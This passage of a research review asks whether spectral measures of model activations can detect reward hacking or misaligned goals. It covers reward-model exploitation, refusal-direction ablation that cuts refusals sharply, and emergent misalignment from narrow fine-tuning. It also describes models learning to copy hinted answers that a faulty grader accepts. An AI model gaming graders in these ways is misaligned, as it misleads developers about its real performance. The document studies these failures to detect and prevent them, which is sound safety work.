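The model can still change its text, though. Developers normally freeze trained reward models during reinforcement learning too, and models learn to exploit them anyway. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a standard definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the average reward but lowers the average of what the reward is meant to measure. Stable rank on Qwen3-8B meets this definition because it scores the worse answer higher in about 16 per cent of RewardBench pairs, so a model would earn more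 reward by switching to the worse answer on one of those prompts.

Almost every imperfect reward is hackable in this sense, so what matters is whether a model learns to exploit it during training. A model might raise stable rank by mixing subjects, languages or formats, which could make its tokens less alike. It might also learn to stop too early. This happened with a different reward in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), where a GRPO run collapsed into very short answers until the researchers imposed a minimum length. Tang and Yang don't report answer length after training or how much stable rank rose.

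### Three or four hundred steps

Tang and Yang's experiments put only mild pressure on stable rank. They trained Qwen2.5 for 400 steps and DeepSeek-R1 for 300, using low-rank adapters, which train a small addition to the original weights without changing them. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) derive a limit, in a simplified one-layer setting, on how far such adapters let the model drift. Tang and Yang also penalised drift from the original model, though the main text gives the strength of that penalty as 0.01 and the appendix gives 0.04.

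Reward hacking can take longer than this to appear. In *ProRetrieval* (2026), a model learned to write search programs for an online shop. With GRPO, its performance peaked at step 300, declined after step 550 and had dropped sharply by step 1,200, as it found programs that exploited the reward. Performance did not decline like this on a second task, searching email. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that dividing by the group's standard deviation can slow exploitation, because it dilutes extreme rewards. SR-GRPO includes that step, so a short run could show no exploitation even if a longer one would.

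Nobody seems to have published a replication of SR-GRPO or a longer training run. Best-of-$N$ selection would be an easy first test because it needs no training. If accuracy kept rising as $N$ went from 16 to 1,000, stable rank would still work under much stronger selection. If accuracy peaked and then fell, the answers with the highest stable rank would show what the exploits look like.

Latent-GRPO, from *Silence the Judge* (2026), also computes its reward from hidden states, without an outside judge. It rewards answers whose final hidden state lies close to the centre of the group, which could reinforce a mistake that most of the group shares. *GeoAlign* still uses a trained reward model or a check of the final answer to decide which answers are good. It uses hidden states to find answers whose states point in an unusual direction for their reward, and replaces those answers with more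 typical ones.

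## Do spectral measures show whether a model has learned the intended goal?

The intended goal is what developers want a model to do, and the training objective is a stand-in for it. A model can score well on the objective even if it has learned something else, such as how to exploit a faulty grader. For a simple class of networks, we can prove that no spectral measure can pick out the models that have learned the wrong goal, even though using stable rank to choose between two answers finds the better one more often than chance.

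### Opposite networks with identical spectra

Suppose a network approves or blocks requests. It turns each request $x_i$ into features $\phi_\theta(x_i)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of every layer before the last, and computes the output $f(x_i) = w^\top \phi_\theta(x_i)$. It approves the request if the output is positive and blocks it if the output is negative. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for harmless requests and $-1$ for harmful ones. The loss $\ell$ depends only on the label times the output, $m_i = y_i f(x_i)$. The logistic loss has this form, and so does squared error, because $(y-f)^2 = (1-yf)^2$ when $y = \pm 1$.

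Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \sum_i \ell'(m_i)\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta\big(w^\top \phi_\theta(x_i)\big), \qquad \Delta w = -\eta \sum_i \ell'(m_i)\, y_i\, \phi_\theta(x_i).$$

Now suppose we train another network with every label flipped, starting with the same $\theta$ but with $-w$ in place of $w$. Each output changes sign along with its label, so $m_i$ stays the same. In $\Delta\theta$, the signs of $y_i$ and $w$ both change and cancel out, so the earlier layers take the same step. In $\Delta w$, only $y_i$ changes sign, so the last layer takes the opposite step and remains the negative of the original. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two networks keep the same $\theta$ and opposite $w$ throughout training.

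For example, take a single feature $\phi = ax$ with $a = 1$, $w = 0.5$ and one input $x = 1$ with label 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-m)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives $a = 1.025$ and $w = 0.55$. If the label is −1 and $w$ starts at −0.5, the same step gives $a = 1.025$ and $w = -0.55$. The feature is the same in both cases, but the outputs are 0.56 and −0.56.

The two networks therefore have the same features for every input at every checkpoint, and $w$ and $-w$ have the same singular value. So every spectral measure of each layer's activations and weights is the same for both networks throughout training. Yet one network approves harmless requests and blocks harmful ones, while the other does the reverse. The argument also works with momentum, Adam and weight decay, as long as both runs use the same batches and any bias in the output layer starts with the opposite sign.

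This also holds for ordinary starting weights. Developers usually draw them from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so $-w$ is exactly as likely as $w$. If they trained a thousand networks on each set of labels, both groups would have the same distribution of spectra. This goes further than rotation invariance, which shows that two layers can share a spectrum but not that ordinary training would produce both layers.

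A similar argument applies to a language model that learns from scratch to answer questions with a single token, "Yes" or "No". If we swap the two answers in the training data and swap their rows in the unembedding matrix, the hidden states change in the same way during training. The model must use separate matrices to read tokens and to score them, because otherwise the swap would also change how it reads the two words.

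The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning from a fixed pretrained model, where "Yes" and "No" already have different meanings. If the model mostly gives the right answers, teaching it the wrong ones may take a larger change, and the spectra could differ.

### Could shortcuts use fewer directions?

The label-flip argument rules out a spectral measure that works for every task, but rank could still correlate with goals on the tasks developers care about. Suppose a model has to solve an arithmetic problem and the prompt contains a hinted answer. The model has to keep track of several intermediate results to solve the problem, but only one number to copy the hint. If most shortcuts were like this, an unusually low rank would be a useful warning sign.

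Other shortcuts could raise effective rank. Memorising the answers to a thousand questions may take many directions, while learning the rule that generates them may take only a few. In Truong and colleagues' grokking experiments, effective rank fell before the networks generalised, so the better solution had the lower rank. The fall in RankMe during Tülu's reinforcement learning is ambiguous, because a model could compress its activations around correct solutions or around a trick that fools the grader. Whether rank indicates the goal is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

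### An audit of three instruction-tuned models

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) uses effective rank to study what changes in a model during instruction and safety training. It compares three base models with their developers' released instruction-tuned versions. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's activations at the last prompt token from the tuned model's. The differences form a matrix that shows how training shifted the activations.

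Nakamura's "effective rank" is the smallest number of directions that account for 95 per cent of the sum of squared singular values. Like Kumar and colleagues' threshold rank, it doesn't use entropy.

Developers normally give a tuned model its prompts in a chat template, which adds markers around the user's message, while base models receive plain text. The measured difference between the two then includes the effect of the markers as well as the effect of training, so Nakamura repeated the measurement with the template applied to both models.

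| Average over layers | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, template on the tuned model only | 46 | 34 | 34 |
| Directions, template on both models | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| The same, for harmless questions | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| The same, for harmful requests with the mean subtracted | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Matching the format cut the count by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. But the matched-format count still depends heavily on centring. Subtracting the mean raises it to between 76 and 80, so most of the apparent concentration comes from one average shift that all the prompts share. Nakamura gives the centred count only for matched formats, so we can't tell how much of the formatting effect would remain after centring.

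A low count also isn't specific to safety. Llama and Gemma needed about 31 to 37 directions for two unrelated contrasts, English against French and questions against statements. That is two to three times the count for harmful requests, but still small compared with the several thousand possible directions. In Qwen, the counts for harmful and harmless prompts were almost the same. Nakamura concludes that low rank is a general property of concepts that models represent linearly, and that it doesn't show that a model is safe.

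### Equal rank, different effects

Nakamura then removed directions from the tuned models' activations in a band of middle layers and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests the models refused.

| Refusal rate | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| Top three directions of the shift removed | 80% | 0% | 54% |
| Three random directions removed | 94% | 99% | 95% |

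Removing the same number of directions had very different effects depending on which were removed. Their order in the spectrum wasn't a reliable guide to their importance either. In Llama, removing only the largest direction reduced refusals to 84 per cent of requests, while removing only the second largest left them at 99 per cent. Removing the top five left refusals at 92 per cent, about the same as removing five random directions. It took removing the top 20 to reduce refusals to 10 per cent.

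The random control is imperfect because random directions probably carry much less of the activations' variance than the top ones. The scoring is also crude. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains any of 15 keywords and as compliance otherwise, even if it is nonsense. Nakamura reports that this scoring agreed completely with a language-model judge on 150 answers, but appears to contradict this by describing seven answers that contain a refusal keyword and that the judge classed as compliant.

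Arditi and colleagues had earlier identified a refusal direction, the difference between a tuned model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The leading direction of Nakamura's matrix had a cosine similarity of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, with or without matched templates. Subtracting the average shift on harmless prompts raised the similarity to 0.77 for Llama, 0.86 for Gemma and 0.50 for Qwen.

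Part of that agreement follows from how the matrix is constructed. After the subtraction, its average column equals Arditi and colleagues' direction minus the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the base model. The average column would match their direction exactly if the base model responded the same way to both kinds of prompt.

Nakamura's most direct evidence against inferring behaviour from a count comes from a small network with 128 hidden units. The network had to give a fixed "safe" answer to certain inputs, and an extra term in the loss spread the change over more directions. Moderate and strong versions of this term both gave a count of about 51. With the moderate version, the network gave the safe answer 86 per cent of the time, and still gave it after Nakamura removed 40 directions. With the strong version, the rate started at 71 per cent and fell to 10 per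 cent after the same removal.

Nakamura notes that the measurement describes the resulting activations, not the computation that produces them, and that it doesn't address deceptive behaviour, jailbreak prompts or fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. A further limit for our question is that models can refuse harmful requests for different reasons. A model that has learned to avoid harm and one that has learned to avoid certain words might have very similar shifts on these prompts.

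### Is misalignment low-dimensional?

Researchers can also look for a spectral sign of bad goals in models they have deliberately made worse. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2025, as Nadaf (2026) describes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to matter.

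Several groups report that this kind of misalignment occupies few directions. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which handles images and text, on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces. They found that ten principal components held 60 to 70 per cent of the variance in the activations, and concluded that the harmful behaviour lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

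That conclusion doesn't follow from the calculation, which uses only the fine-tuned model's activations. Healthy models can be far more concentrated, as Wang found in the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B. Gulati and Raval's count also didn't vary with how misaligned the model was. When they raised the rank of their adapters from 8 to 256, the average misalignment score rose from 39 to 71 out of 100, but about ten components still held 60 to 70 per cent of the variance.

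In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after fine-tuning. They found that activations shifted in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts, using random vectors as a baseline for the overlap. They also explained 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores using how strongly the original model's activations for each question pointed along 150 fixed directions. Both results depend on the directions of activations, which a spectrum does not include.

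### Removing one subspace

Nadaf's July 2026 experiment is a stronger test because it changes the activations during training. Nadaf first had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt calling the speaker reckless and once after one calling the speaker careful. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflects what the model had been told about the speaker. Nadaf calls the main directions of this difference a persona subspace.

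Subspaces from four unrelated domains, including code, overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random subspaces would overlap by less than 0.001. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning.

| Model | Broadly misaligned answers |
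|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace of equal rank removed | 27.5% |
| Original model with the persona subspace added | up to 45.4% |
| Original model with a random vector added | none |

Removing the persona subspace gave a different result from removing a random subspace with the same number of directions, so the number of directions removed doesn't determine the outcome. But the experiment doesn't show that effective rank would have been the same in both runs, because it didn't match the two subspaces for their share of the activations' variance, which spectral measures depend on.

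Nadaf did find another kind of spectral difference. The participation ratio of the loss's curvature was 3.55 for a set of persona-related weight directions and 7.12 for a random set, so the curvature was concentrated in fewer directions in the persona set than in the random set. This ratio can't serve as a general warning sign, because researchers have to find the persona directions before they can calculate it. Nadaf also didn't measure the corresponding directions for harmless fine-tuning, and those might show the same concentration.

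Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, and its score for giving bad advice in the training domain fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to portray bad characters. When Nadaf removed the subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about 36 per cent, so a model that is already misaligned may also express its misalignment in other ways.

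The effect of an intervention depends on the operation as well as the direction. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt on a smaller Qwen model, in which steering activations away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. Their explanation is that training compensates for the constant steering. Removing a direction doesn't have this effect, because it leaves nothing along that direction to compensate for.

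### How robust is the phenomenon?

All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, and Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across models with public weights. Even in Nadaf's own runs on code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the supposedly harmless educational version.

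In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how easily the behaviour can be reversed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed well behaved during the second round of risky training. This apparent resistance was largely a result of answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. Answer length could also affect a spectral comparison.

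Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the change. Earlier work had reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned suddenly as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn at about step 200, but it didn't correspond to the model's behaviour and didn't recur clearly in later rounds. They conclude that existing demonstrations may overstate how robust emergent misalignment is, but not that it is unreal. Researchers would need to test a spectral measure on several models with matched data before treating it as a sign of misalignment.

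### Detecting reward hacking with a reference

Methods for detecting reward hacking from inside a model have had more success, but they use information that a spectrum lacks. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compare each answer with answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. They train a reward model, called InfoRM, to compress each answer into a latent vector $s$ that keeps mainly what predicts human preferences. If the earlier answers have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is

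$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu) = \sum_k \frac{\big(v_k^\top (s-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\lambda_k$ and $v_k$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. The spectrum supplies only the $\lambda_k$. The formula also needs the directions $v_k$ and the location $\mu$.

The toy layer, with eigenvalues 7, 1, 1 and 1, shows the difference this makes. An answer 4 units from the mean along the leading direction has a squared distance of $16/7 \approx 2.3$, while an answer 4 units away along any of the other three has a squared distance of 16. Miao and colleagues flag an answer if its distance would be exceeded less than 1 per cent of the time under a normal distribution. In four dimensions the threshold for the squared distance is 13.3, so they would flag only the second answer.

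If reinforcement learning moved every answer by the same amount in the same direction, every answer might become an outlier, but the centred spectrum of the answers wouldn't change, so neither would an effective rank computed from it.

In tests with four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently much further from the earlier distribution in InfoRM's compressed latent space than normal answers were. Miao and colleagues didn't see this pattern in standard reward models, so the result depends on InfoRM's latent space. GPT-4 checked for common kinds of hacking, so its labels could miss unfamiliar ones. An unusual answer can also be good, although the normal answers in these tests stayed close to the earlier distribution.

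### Known directions and visible hacks

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) scores each attempt at a task by projecting its hidden states onto a direction associated with taking shortcuts. A randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97 per cent of the time. For directions that represent wordiness, formality and code style, the figure was between 51 and 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Each measurement uses one direction, so the difference comes entirely from which direction is used. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked hacking less consistently than the shortcut direction.

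But a detector can be accurate without being useful. In a small informal experiment, a model learned to copy a wrong answer that appeared in its prompt and that a faulty grader accepted. A linear probe on the activations detected this almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the prompt detected it perfectly and didn't require access to the activations. Before the model began to write, when a warning would have helped most, the probe did little better than chance.

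A probe would be more useful for detecting a hack hidden behind plausible reasoning. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen hacks that the model already produces occasionally, and small models may rarely produce hidden ones. When the same experimenter required the model to show its working, it learned to solve the problems honestly. A fair test of whether hacks can be detected from a model's internals should therefore include hacks that a reader or a simple output check would miss.

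### Drift in the weights

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking in the model's weights. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt and tracked the leading singular direction of the change in each weight matrix. In a clean run, the directions at steps 20 and 80 had an average similarity of about 0.8. In a run where the model learned to hack, the average was roughly 0.2 lower, and the similarity fell below 0.1 in some layers.

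This measure compares directions rather than counting them, so it can detect a change in direction that leaves the spectrum unchanged. But ordinary training reached the hacking stage within about 50 steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the change came early enough to be a warning. An abrupt shift to any new skill might produce a similar change in direction.

Deng and colleagues also used the idea to prevent hacking. They trained the model briefly on clean examples, took the leading directions of the resulting weight changes, and restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. The table shows the model's true reward, measured without the loophole.

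| Training | Peak | After two passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Restricted to 1 trusted direction | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Restricted to 5 trusted directions | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Restricted to 10 trusted directions | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The restriction delayed hacking without lowering the peak. Two other stabilising methods also fell to zero, but Deng and colleagues didn't test a random subspace of the same rank, the control that made Nadaf's result convincing. Without it, we can't tell whether the trusted directions mattered or any tight restriction would have slowed discovery of the loophole. They describe the work as preliminary.

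All these methods need somebody to supply examples of acceptable or unacceptable behaviour, whether as earlier answers, a known shortcut direction or clean training data. SR-GRPO's stable rank needs no such examples, which saves the work of collecting them, but it contains no information about what the developers want.

### A test with matched pairs

None of these studies compares spectral measures between models that differ only in their goals, with equal capability and the same training settings. The model from Deng and colleagues' hacking run ended up much worse at mathematics than the one from their clean run, so a difference in rank between the two could reflect ability rather than goals. Nadaf's comparison of insecure and educational code comes closer, because the code is identical and only the framing differs. But the resulting models' behaviour didn't differ as expected, so it isn't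 clear that they had different goals.

Researchers could build better pairs with a task in which two goals usually lead to the same answer. Suppose each question comes with an opinion from an expert who is right 98 per cent of the time. One model of each pair earns its reward for giving the correct answer, and the other earns it for agreeing with the expert. The experiment would then have four steps:

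1. Train both models from the same checkpoint, on the same questions in the same order, with the same settings and random seed.
2. Confirm that they are equally accurate when the expert is right, and that they give different answers when the expert is wrong.
3. Measure effective rank on new questions where the expert is right. On questions where the expert is wrong, the answers alone would reveal the goal.
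4. Use some pairs to choose a rule, such as "the model with the lower rank follows the expert", and apply it unchanged to the others.

If rank carried no information about the goal, the rule would be right for about half of the new pairs. With 30 new pairs, it would have to be right for at least 21 for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Researchers would also need to train several models with the same goal and different seeds to see how much rank varies by chance. They should compare the rule with simpler signals such as the loss, the length of the answers and a linear probe.

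The rule might succeed only because copying an expert is easier than working out the answer. Researchers could check this by testing the unchanged rule on tasks where the shortcut is harder, or where both goals are about equally difficult. Rao and colleagues' financial questions, which have safe and risky answers of similar length, could be one such task. The label-flip networks would be a useful negative control, because any difference between their spectra would reveal a measurement error.

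Even a rule that passed all these tests would need information about what the developers want. They might prefer a model that defers to the expert, for instance when the expert is a doctor with legal responsibility for the decision. The model with the unintended goal would then have the intended one, and vice versa, although neither model's spectrum had changed.
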